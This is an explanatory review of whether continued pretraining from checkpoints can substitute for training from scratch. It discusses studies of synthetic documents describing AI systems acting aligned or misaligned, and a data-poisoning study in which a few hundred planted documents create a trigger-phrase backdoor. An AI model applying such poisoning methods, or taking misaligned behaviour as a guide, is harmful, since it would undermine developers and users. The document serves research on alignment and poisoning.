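# Continued pretraining from released checkpoints as a substitute for training from scratch

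## What continued pretraining replaces and what it is meant to estimate

Continued pretraining is further training of an existing language model on plain documents, with the same objective as before. Developers use it to adapt a general model to a new domain, such as computer code, or to another language. Researchers also use it to find out what a model would have been like if its original training data had been different. They take a model that someone else has released, train it a little further on altered data, and treat the result as evidence about a model trained on the altered data from the start. The strength of that evidence depends on how the two procedures differ.

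### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are random when training starts. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how much probability the network gave to the tokens that really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The aim is to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The loss does not directly measure honesty or obedience, so if the finished model tends to choose the deceptive option in a described scenario, that tendency, or disposition, is a by-product of predicting text.

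The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. It usually rises over the first steps, stays high for most of the run and then decays, so that late batches change the weights only slightly. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of recent gradients, called the optimizer state, and use them to scale each update. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training, sometimes with the optimizer state. Resuming a run exactly where it stopped also requires the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the order of the remaining data, but many released models include only the weights.

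Training happens in stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how text about AI systems affects a model's conduct, used a fairly typical sequence. Its models, with 6.9 billion parameters, were first pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining followed, with 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents and a refreshed learning rate. These two stages produced a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training then turned it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and a round of direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse.

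Each of these base models took about 20,000 hours to train on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, so comparing four datasets this way takes about 80,000 hours. Tice and colleagues did not have enough compute to repeat runs with different random seeds, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance. The only reason to substitute continued pretraining is that it takes less compute. They also ran a variant of this kind, which continued from a finished base model for 1 billion tokens, less than a five-hundredth of the text in a full run.

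### Two effects and their ratio

Let D be the original training data and D′ the same data after an intervention, with documents added, removed or rewritten. Write train(s, D) for the model that results from training on D from starting weights s, and b for some measured behaviour, for example the misalignment rate: the share of test scenarios in which a model picks the action labelled misaligned. The from-scratch effect is

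F = b(train(random, D′)) − b(train(random, D)).

For the substitute, take a checkpoint c from a run on D, some further data X, and an altered version X′. The continued effect is

C = b(train(c, X′)) − b(train(c, X)).

Both runs in C start from the same weights and use the same schedule and number of tokens. The run on X is a sham run, like the sham operation in a surgical trial. Leaving it out and subtracting the released base model's behaviour instead would save money, but the difference would then include the effects that any further training would have had on the model. These effects can be large. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes how models with very long pretraining become more prone to lose some of their original predictive ability when they train further.

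Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) give the purest version of C in *Rewriting History*. They number a run's saved checkpoints M₁, M₂ and so on, and call the text between checkpoints t−1 and t the batch Dₜ. To make a counterfactual version of Mₜ, they edit Dₜ, return to the earlier checkpoint with its optimizer state, and retrain on the edited batch in the original order. Following the general literature on causality, they define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change in the data, even if the data are not the only cause and the behaviour does not disappear. Rerunning the same stretch of training from the same start, with the same text in the same order, gave different results each time, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors. They therefore repeated every condition, including the unedited one, three or five times.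 If C is smaller than the spread between identical reruns, it is not yet evidence of an effect.

For Nadkarni and colleagues C is the answer to the question they asked, namely what a given batch does at a given point in training. The difficulty starts when somebody uses C as an estimate of F. The transfer ratio measures how well that goes:

R = C / F.

If an intervention lowers the misalignment rate by 20 points from scratch (F) and by 15 points in a continued run (C), the ratio R = C/F is 0.75. An R above 1 means the continued run overstates the effect, and an R below 0 means it gets the direction wrong. R is unreliable when F is small. If the true from-scratch effect is 1 point and measurements can be off by 2, R can take almost any value, so a study that reports R should also report C and F.

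How close R must be to 1 depends on the use. To find out whether stories about deceptive machines make a model more or less deceptive, continued pretraining only has to give an effect with the same sign as training from scratch. For a developer choosing among five candidate datasets with money for one full run, it has to rank the datasets in the same order. To support a claim such as "removing this text would cut the misalignment rate by 10 points", it has to give an effect of the same size.

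Continued runs can agree with from-scratch runs in one of these ways but not another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three interventions have from-scratch effects of −30, −10 and +5 points. If continued runs give −12, −4 and +2, the signs and the ranking are right and the ratio is a constant 0.4, so one from-scratch run would be enough to rescale the rest. If they give −4, −12 and +2, all the signs are right, but the ranking is wrong and the developer picks the wrong dataset. If they give −3, +1 and +6, the ranking is right but the sign of the second effect is wrong. Including "no intervention" in the ranking, with an effect of zero by definition, rules out this last case, because a ranking that places zero correctly also gets every sign right.

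### Why the two effects can differ

Continued pretraining differs most obviously from training from scratch in the dose. When Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI throughout training, these made up about 1% of the text, or 5.5 billion tokens. Their continued runs used 0.5 billion such tokens, an eleventh as many, but at about fifty times the concentration, since they made up half of the run. The other half was replay, text from the midtraining data that limits forgetting. "The same intervention" could therefore mean the same number of altered tokens or the same share of the run. A researcher can match both only if the continued run is as long as the original one.

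The two designs also differ in when the altered documents appear. A from-scratch run spreads them over the whole of training, and later text partly overwrites the effect of earlier text. A continued run puts them last. This should push R above 1 in base models, and Tice and colleagues did find that documents inserted later moved their base models further. Post-training adds more text after either kind of run, so R can differ before and after it.

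Even if a researcher could equalise dose and timing, the starting weights would still differ, and the outcome of training can depend on the path as well as on the total set of documents. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) call one form of this primacy bias, where a network that first trains on one task ends up worse at a second task than a network that starts the second task from random weights. In continued pretraining, documents present from the start may help form the model's internal features, while documents that arrive late may have to be learned using features that formed without them. If those features resist change, R falls below 1.

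A continued run can add documents the base model never trained on, but it can't undo training on documents in the original data; it can only leave out similar ones from then on. Nadkarni and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. They looked at simple facts, such as the capital of France, that the model had first got right at a particular checkpoint. They removed every document that mentioned both halves of the fact ("Paris" and "France") from the batch just before that checkpoint. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either half suppressed learning completely, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the batch. In the opposite experiment, they moved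 documents with both halves into an earlier batch, and the model got more of the facts right early in every case, though never all of them.

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several reasons why removal worked only in part. Batches they had not edited may have already contained the same facts, the model might piece facts together across documents, or their search may have missed relevant text. If earlier batches are even part of the explanation, the result is discouraging for finished base models, which have already trained on all of their pretraining data. These experiments took place within the first few thousand steps of training, when the model had seen much less text.

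### The warm-starting result

The best-known evidence that the training path matters comes from image classification. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied whether, when a dataset keeps growing, a network should resume training from its old weights (a "warm start") or restart from random ones. They randomly split a set of labelled images into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then trained it on both halves together. They trained a second network on the full set from random weights. By the end, both networks had used the same images, and the two halves came from the same distribution, so the task did not change during training.

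The warm-started and fresh-started networks fitted their training images about equally well, but the warm-started ones usually did worse on held-out images. The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks trained with the Adam optimizer, with the fresh start first and the warm start second.

| Image set | ResNet-18 (deep convolutional network) | Three-layer perceptron | Logistic regression |
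|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 39.4 / 36.1 | 33.8 / 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 10.2 / 9.9 |
| SVHN | 93.6 / 93.5 | 76.7 / 69.4 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

Logistic regression lost almost nothing, as expected, because its loss surface is convex and the starting point should not matter much. The deep network on CIFAR-10 showed damage after only a few epochs (passes over the data) on the half-sized set, and smaller first portions did more damage. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) also reports more harm from smaller first portions, and similar harm when the first round uses wrong labels.

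To see whether better settings could close the gap, Ash and Adams tried all combinations of four batch sizes and three learning rates, varying them between rounds. Some warm-started networks did catch up, but they took about as long as networks trained from scratch. Their final weights also bore little relation to their starting weights, so they had in effect caught up by forgetting the first round. Standard forms of regularisation did not close the gap either.

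What did close it was a trick they call "shrink and perturb". Before the second round, multiply every weight θ by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise p:

θ ← λθ + p.

This is an ordinary warm start when λ = 1 and no noise is added, and a fresh start when λ = 0. In a test that fed a ResNet 1,000 new images at a time, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of a fresh start with much less training.

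Their explanation is that once a network has fitted the first half of the images, it has almost no loss left on them, so they contribute little to the gradient and the new images dominate the updates. Shrinking the weights restores the balance by raising the loss on the old images. In a simple network of L layers (with ReLU activations and no bias terms or batch normalisation), multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^L, which leaves the top-scoring class unchanged but makes the network much less confident. Adding noise without shrinking was a poor substitute. The best setting reached 54.4% in 165 minutes, while fresh starts reached 55.2% in 34 minutes.

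*Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) also reports that naive continued training is slower and less accurate than retraining, and that adding shrink and perturb makes it better than retraining on both measures. Lyle and colleagues closed the CIFAR-10 gap differently, by raising the learning rate again for the second round while holding the overall size of the weights fixed, so that each update was large relative to the weights it changed. This suggests that much of the deficit comes from how the second round is run, and not simply from its starting weights.

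### From image classifiers to language models

The warm-starting problem, in which the same data can yield a worse model when part of it comes first, may not carry over to language models, mainly because they repeat their data far less. In their leading example, Ash and Adams made 350 passes over half the images and then 350 over all of them, with no data augmentation (random crops or flips). A language model typically makes about one pass over its pretraining text, so each new batch is text it has not trained on before, and its training loss is already close to its loss on unseen text. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares networks that reuse a finite dataset with networks that always get fresh examples. In realistic settings, the two had similar test performance. The difference was larger with small samples and without augmentation, which is roughly the setting Ash and Adams used.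 The argument does not require exactly one pass. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model that went through 200 billion tokens twice did about as well as one that had 400 billion different tokens.

The gradient explanation supports the same conclusion. The imbalance arises because the network's loss on the old images is already close to zero. After one pass over a large body of text, a language model still has substantial loss on that text, so old and new documents of the same kind should continue to produce gradients of similar size. This is an inference rather than a measurement, but it looks fairly safe if the mechanism is right.

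A second concern, unrelated to language, is loss of plasticity, the declining ability of a network to learn from new data after long training. Ash and Adams compared a warm start with a fresh one, but the continued effect C compares two warm starts, so any general quality lost by starting from a checkpoint is lost in both runs and cancels in the subtraction. A change in how strongly the model responds to new data does not cancel. If the base model has become less responsive, C will be smaller for the same documents, while F will be unchanged.

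The evidence on language models is mixed. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small GPT model (0.1 billion parameters) on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained it on a mixture of those articles and web text. Unlike in several of their image experiments, resetting all the weights before the second stage did not beat the plain warm start, because the model lost more by discarding what it had learned than it gained in plasticity. As in the image results, though, the warm start got worse the longer the first stage had run, and shrink and perturb improved on it.

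Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested directly for plasticity loss. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the embedding table) on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each, and after every cycle measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The larger models improved at first, presumably because learning one language helps with another, but every model eventually got worse. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model didn't decline until after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. Plasticity also declined when the languages were mixed together, so the loss doesn't depend on abrupt switches between languages.

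The 83-million-parameter model reached that point after seven cycles, or more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, whereas Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 80. The margin is narrower for larger models, because the number of tokens needed to reach that point grows more slowly than model size. Extrapolating with any precision from 314 million parameters to several billion would be rash.

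Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a milder effect that sets in gradually. From more than 450 training runs they fitted a formula for the loss L after two stages, with D₁ tokens in the first and D₂ in the second:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where A, E and the α's are positive constants. A longer first stage gives a better starting point, through the factor D₁^(−α₁). It also shrinks the exponent on D₂, from α₂ towards α₂ − α₃ log D₁, so each further doubling of the second stage removes a smaller fraction of the remaining loss. The formula fitted better than versions without the interaction term α₃ log D₁, and it held for continued pretraining on code and on mathematics, with replay and without.

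If the second stage is long enough, a pretrained model can end up worse than one trained from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) calls this "ossification" and found it in small pretrained models, which never caught up with from-scratch ones when new data was plentiful. In *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), models that start from a multilingual checkpoint lead at first in the target language, but from-scratch models overtake them after roughly 144 to 283 billion tokens. Most continued runs that substitute for pretraining from scratch on different data are far shorter, so they end before this crossover. The slower response that Liew and Kato measured could still affect them, because it grows with the length of the first stage, and released base models have often had a very long one.

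These five studies, from *FIRE* to *ATLAS*, measured how well a model predicts text, usually in a new language or domain. None measured a disposition, which may shift on far less text than a model needs to learn Vietnamese. Loss of plasticity should pull the transfer ratio below 1, while recency should push it above 1. Only experiments with both designs can show which effect is larger for a given disposition.

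## Experiments that ran the same intervention both ways

Few researchers have tested the same intervention both when training from scratch and when continuing from a checkpoint. Tice and colleagues did so to study a disposition, using synthetic documents about AI. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had earlier compared early and late use of labels that mark undesirable text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied data poisoning in from-scratch runs and in a resumed run. Late training had a larger effect than training from scratch in some of these comparisons and a smaller effect in others, and in one case the two effects had opposite signs.

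### Documents about AI, early and late

Tice and colleagues used several language models to write 14.9 million synthetic documents, about 11 billion tokens. In each document an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, and it takes the aligned action in roughly half of them and the misaligned action in the rest. The documents include news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each is based on the scenario in one of 2,671 test questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and podcasts about AI safety. To test whether the effect generalised, they used another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook, that had no matching documents. Every question offers two actions, and the misalignment rate is an average over eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders).

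The documents entered training at one of three times:

- **Throughout:** 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining, about 1% of the text in each.
- **Midtraining only:** the same 0.5 billion midtraining tokens, with ordinary pretraining before them.
- **Continued:** those 0.5 billion tokens again, mixed half and half with replay, in 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining on the finished base model. The learning rate rose again to its midtraining peak of 0.000225 and decayed to zero over about 240 steps.

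Tice and colleagues describe the continued stage as the final 1% of base-model training, but 1 billion tokens out of 551 billion is about 0.2%. All the models then went through the same post-training. The table gives misalignment rates in percent. "Articles" refers to the questions with matching documents, and "Textbook" refers to the held-out questions. "HHH" means the system prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

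| Synthetic documents | Base, Articles | Base, Textbook | Post-trained, Articles | Post-trained, Articles, HHH | Post-trained, Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| Aligned, continued | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
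| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned, continued | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 39.0 |

Each effect is a row's value minus the first row's value, and the transfer ratio R is the late effect divided by the matching "throughout" effect. For the aligned documents in post-trained models, for example, F is 13.2 − 34.9 = −21.7 points and C is 15.2 − 34.9 = −19.7 points, so R = C/F = 0.91.

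| Late insertion | Base, Articles | Base, Textbook | Post-trained, Articles | Post-trained, Articles, HHH | Post-trained, Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, midtraining only | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Aligned, continued | 1.23 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 3.7 | F near zero | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Misaligned, continued | 4.7 | F near zero | −1.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

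The study has no sham run, meaning one that continues training on replay data alone. The values of C for the continued runs therefore compare them with the original base model and include any effect of the extra training itself.

### Aligned documents: close agreement after post-training

In the base models, documents added late in training had the larger effect, as the recency argument predicts. The ratios may understate this difference, because a misalignment rate can't fall below zero. On the Articles questions, the baseline was 44.7% and the from-scratch effect was −35.5 points, so R, which reached 1.23, could not have exceeded 1.26.

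Post-training erased that advantage. The misalignment rate of the continued model rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, while that of the model trained with the documents throughout rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%. These changes are approximate because the prompts for base and post-trained models differ somewhat. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to their post-training safety data, which was mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Late insertion would have looked better if only the base models had been measured, but the two methods were about equal in the assistants, which are the models that matter for most purposes.

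The remaining gap of 2 points is not much larger than the standard errors, which are 1.5 points for the "throughout" model and 0.7 for the continued one. Tice and colleagues tried four system prompts on each of the two question sets, and R ranges from 0.85 to 1.00 across the eight combinations. Under every prompt, R is about 0.06 lower on the held-out questions than on the Articles questions. Documents present from the start may generalise slightly better, but all eight ratios come from the same pair of models, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

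A second pair gives a better idea of the uncertainty in R. Tice and colleagues repeated the aligned-document conditions on a corpus from which they had removed most text about AI. Without a system prompt, the post-trained rates on the Articles questions were 30.8% with no synthetic documents, 15.6% with documents throughout and 11.9% with continued pretraining, so R was 1.24. Under the other three system prompts R was between 0.75 and 0.81, and on the held-out questions it ranged from 0.73 to 1.31. The main pair's R of 0.91 is therefore best read as about 1, give or take perhaps 0.3, which is still a strong result for a procedure that takes so little compute.

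The midtraining-only model is harder to explain. It used the same 0.5 billion tokens as the continued model but earlier, so if recency alone mattered, its rate should fall between those of the other two. It does in the base models, but after post-training it has the highest rate of the three, 24.2%, and the same is true on the filtered corpus. The runs also differed in density, since the documents made up about 1% of midtraining but half of the continued run. Training on a high concentration of the documents may have a more lasting effect than spreading them thinly, or the final decay of the learning rate may make the model retain whatever dominates the data at that point. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the continued stage changed timing, density and the number of learning-rate cycles together.

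### Misaligned documents: opposite signs

The misaligned documents gave a very different result. In base models, both runs showed effects in the same direction, but the continued run overstated the effect nearly fivefold on the Articles questions (+28.8 points, against +6.1 from scratch). On the Textbook questions, the from-scratch effect was only half a point, too small for a meaningful ratio. A researcher with only the continued run would report that stories about misaligned AI strongly increase misalignment in general, whereas the from-scratch model shows a modest increase on scenarios it had read about and none elsewhere.

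After post-training, the two interventions had opposite effects. The model that had misaligned documents throughout training ended up with less misalignment than the baseline (26.9% against 34.9%), while the continued model ended up with more (45.7%). This holds for both sets of questions and all four system prompts. Researchers use continued pretraining to answer this sort of question, and here it would have led them to conclude that bad examples of AI conduct in the pretraining data make an assistant worse, when training from scratch showed that they make it somewhat better.

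Tice and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on earlier work with toxic text. A model trained on a lot of undesirable behaviour early may form a clearer internal representation of it, which post-training can then suppress. Documents added in the last few hundred steps would shift the model's behaviour without forming as clear a representation. If this is right, changing the dose or learning rate in the continued run will not correct the sign of the effect, because the sign depends on how the features formed.

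There are also reasons to doubt the from-scratch run. Its misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens), although the share of misaligned documents in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious misconfiguration that would explain the drop. Of all the models, the baseline had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% averaged over both orders, so a position bias pulls a rate of 27% or 35% upwards. This could explain some of the apparent improvement over the baseline, but probably not all of it, since the gap with the HHH prompt is 12.6 points and only a very large bias would close it. A second from-scratch run with misaligned documents and a different random seed would help settle the question more than additional continued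 runs would.

For aligned documents after post-training, the study supports all three uses of a continued run: predicting the sign, ranking and approximate size of effects. When misaligned documents are added to the comparison, the continued runs still correctly rank aligned above misaligned, but they wrongly place "no intervention" between the two. In the from-scratch models, it comes last.

### Side effects and later fine-tuning

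The models trained on aligned documents also scored lower on general ability. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the post-trained baseline scored 49%, the model with aligned documents throughout scored 45%, and the midtraining-only and continued models scored 47% each. Whether the "throughout" model or the continued model lost more depended on the test. The "throughout" model lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy (simple science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), where the continued model lost 2 and 3. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the continued model lost 6 points and the "throughout" model lost 2.

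We can probably learn little about the documents from these differences. On the filtered corpus, including aligned documents throughout training did not lower scores on ARC-Easy or PIQA, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 35% to 24%. When two runs of the same intervention show losses on different benchmarks, the likelier cause is ordinary variation between pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues mention the reshuffled data order and the lack of repeated seeds. So continued pretraining gave roughly the right answer about the size of the loss, which is not large, but no usable answer about which abilities suffer.

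Tice and colleagues also tested whether the effects would survive further fine-tuning unrelated to alignment. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, with nearly the same settings as in supervised fine-tuning. The models generally kept their misalignment rates from the end of post-training and did not drift back towards those of their base models. This suggests that the measured differences last, but it doesn't bear directly on R, since they discuss the result by type of pretraining data and not by when the documents entered training.

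### What the two designs did not share

Five things differed between the "throughout" and continued models besides timing, and they push in different directions.

- **Synthetic tokens.** The smaller number in the continued run should lower R. The handicap may be small in practice: in the runs that Tice and colleagues tracked through midtraining, the misalignment rate usually reached its final level early, which suggests that much of the text was redundant.
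- **Density.** With aligned documents, the much higher concentration in the continued run probably raised R.
- **Data order.** The continued models branch off the baseline and share its history. The "throughout" models are separate runs with reshuffled data, so F contains the difference between two pretraining runs as well as the effect of the documents.
- **Extra training.** The continued models went through one more learning-rate cycle than the baseline.
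- **Seeds.** With one model per condition, the standard errors describe only variation between prompt formats, and a different seed could move a rate by more than that.

Because of the first two differences, this experiment compares whole recipes, one with a large, diluted dose throughout training and the other with a small, concentrated dose at the end. That is the right comparison for testing whether a recipe that takes less compute can replace one that takes more, but it is less useful for learning why.

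### Preference labels: late use fell short

The earlier experiment by Korbak and colleagues supported the opposite conclusion. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to stop them producing three kinds of undesirable text: offensive comments, personal data and Python code that breaks the usual style rules. Their most successful method was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer rates each sentence or line of the training text and a marker in front of it labels it as good or bad. The model still learns from the bad text but associates it with the "bad" marker, so the user starts generation with the "good" marker. With labels throughout training, the average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining.

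For the late version, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had used 50% or 90% of the training budget and switched to labelled text for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. They call this finetuning, but it is continued pretraining in the terms used here, because the text is the same web text or code as before, with markers added. The comparison is cleaner than that of Tice and colleagues in one important way, because all the models trained on the same total number of tokens, with the same batches in the same order. Korbak and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for the late runs, so poorly chosen settings probably don't explain the gap.

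And there was a gap. Neither late version matched labels throughout on any of the three tasks, and the difference was marked for toxicity and personal data. On personal data, where the score counts detected items per character, labels throughout gave 0.0013, labels for the last 1.66 billion tokens 0.0018, and labels for the last 300 million 0.0023. (The text attributes the last figure to "3.3B tokens", evidently a slip for 330 million.) If b₀ is the score of a model that never had labels, the transfer ratios are

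R = (b₀ − 0.0018) / (b₀ − 0.0013) and R = (b₀ − 0.0023) / (b₀ − 0.0013),

which are below 1 for any b₀ above 0.0023, and lower for the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues describe labels throughout as "two to three times more effective" than the 300-million-token version. If that refers to the reduction achieved, the shorter run's R lies between a third and a half.

The difference was larger in another test, where a second language model searched for prompts that would draw out the undesirable text and improved them over ten rounds. On personal data, the model trained with labels throughout took all ten rounds to reach the average score that a late-labelled model had after the first.

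### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is sharpest for base models. Korbak and colleagues, who measured R without any post-training, found it below 1, while Tice and colleagues found it above 1. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference is what the model had to learn. A model trained with preference labels must learn to sort all of its text into two kinds and keep them apart during generation. This involves every topic in the corpus, so it seems natural that more practice helps. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents cover only what an AI does when it faces a choice, and they stay close to the test questions.

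The late runs also handled their shorter length differently. In Korbak's experiment, every sentence carried a label whether labelling started early or late, so starting late reduced the number of labelled tokens but not their density. Tice and colleagues raised the density of synthetic tokens about fiftyfold in their late run. At the original 1%, that run would have held only 10 million synthetic tokens, and their result might have looked much more like Korbak's.

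The experiments also differ in whether late training had to remove a habit or add one. Before the labels were introduced, Korbak's models had already learned from billions of unlabelled tokens to produce offensive text and personal data, and the late stage had to undo some of that. Tice's baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, so the aligned documents also had to displace existing expectations about AI. But a rate close to 50% on two-option questions looks more like a weak tendency than a firm habit, and should be easier to shift.

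Scale is the last candidate, and the hardest to assess. Korbak's models were over fifty times smaller than Tice's and trained on less than a hundredth of the text, but the amounts of data added late were similar, at 300 million labelled tokens for Korbak and 500 million synthetic tokens for Tice. Larger models usually learn more from the same number of examples, which would make late insertion more effective in Tice's experiment. But as Korbak and colleagues note, larger models also tend to retain what they have already learned, which would make it less effective.

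No experiment has varied these four factors one at a time. The contrast between removal and addition has the most support from other work, because deletion also partly failed in Nadkarni and colleagues' fact-learning experiments. Someone planning to remove a behaviour by continued pretraining should expect an R below 1 and treat a null result as uninformative.

### Poisoned data: the same pattern in both designs

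Souly and colleagues instead wanted to know whether an attacker who adds malicious documents to a training set needs to control a fixed share of the set or a fixed number of documents. The malicious documents create a backdoor, a response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Because a small, known set of documents causes this behaviour, the experiment also serves as a study of how a data intervention changes a model.

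Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three seeds for each number of documents. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It also appeared at about the same relative point in each run, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

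For the second part, they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with released code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states, from a checkpoint halfway through its 143,000 steps. One stated purpose was to test whether resuming closely approximates the dynamics of full pretraining. They restored the optimizer state and batch size and varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on, regardless of their share.

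The two designs agree on a rule, but they don't provide an R because the behaviours and the measures of success differed. The resumed model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger, which is a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish. The shares of poisoned data were also very different. The most heavily poisoned from-scratch model, the smallest one trained on half the usual data with 500 poisoned documents, had only about 0.014% poisoned tokens, well below the lowest share in the resumed runs. The rule is more credible because it held across such different ranges, but a matched comparison would have run the same backdoor both ways.

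Under this rule, a study that uses continued pretraining could set its dose by keeping the number of altered documents the same as in the from-scratch run it stands in for, and letting their share rise. The rule may not carry over to documents about how AI systems behave, though. A response to a fixed trigger is close to memorisation, and little in ordinary text contradicts it, whereas the web is full of text about AI behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that the model needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch held a high proportion of them. They suggest that learning takes a certain number of successive weight updates on the relevant data, and that packing samples into fewer batches reduces the number of updates. If so, each document in a half-synthetic batch, such as those of Tice and colleagues, has less effect than it would in a batch with a smaller synthetic share.

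### Starting point and decay

Souly and colleagues also varied the starting checkpoint, using those at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, roughly a quarter, a half and nearly all of the way through Pythia's pretraining. They trained each on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples, with three seeds per condition. With the learning rate held at the same low value, all three had learned the backdoor after about four batches. The number was much the same with the original learning rate for each point, though results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier. These results show no sign of a loss of plasticity, but Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 43 tokens per parameter by the end, and many recent base models have been trained on far more.

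How long the backdoor lasted matters more for the substitution. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the backdoor faded slowly, in one case roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, even though the backdoor had reached nearly 100% success with every mixture before clean training began. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. But two continued runs that look identical at the end of training can evidently differ in how well their effects last, and measuring straight after the last altered batch misses this difference.

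The backdoor also became more precise with time. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language for phrases that only resembled the trigger, and a short stretch of clean training mostly stopped this. A from-scratch run includes such stretches automatically, since clean text follows nearly every altered document. A continued run that ends on altered text has none, so it may exaggerate both the strength of an effect and how far it spreads to similar cases. This would fit Tice's results, in which misaligned documents added late had a large effect on questions without matching documents, but almost none in the from-scratch run, although nobody has tested the connection. A simple precaution is to follow the altered text with some ordinary text in both the treated and sham runs, and to measure before and after the ordinary text.

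### Partial pairs from 2025 and 2026

Other recent studies have only part of a paired design. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten separate data experiments in the same run, and repeated this at three other sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments included made-up facts, leaked benchmark answers and poisoned documents, and together changed 1.8% of the tokens. Beforehand, they checked whether the experiments would interfere with one another by briefly continuing training from an existing checkpoint. Each of these short runs included one experiment's data, as about 1% of the text, and they measured the outcomes of the other experiments.

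The continued runs showed no significant interference. Interference was detectable in such runs, since in a separate test, training on the answers to one science benchmark raised the score on a related one by 6.2 points. The from-scratch run then reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each used a separate run, as expected if the experiments were independent. This indirectly supports using continued pretraining to predict whether two interventions interact. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not compare effect sizes between the two designs, and they considered the continued test unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, on verbatim memorisation.

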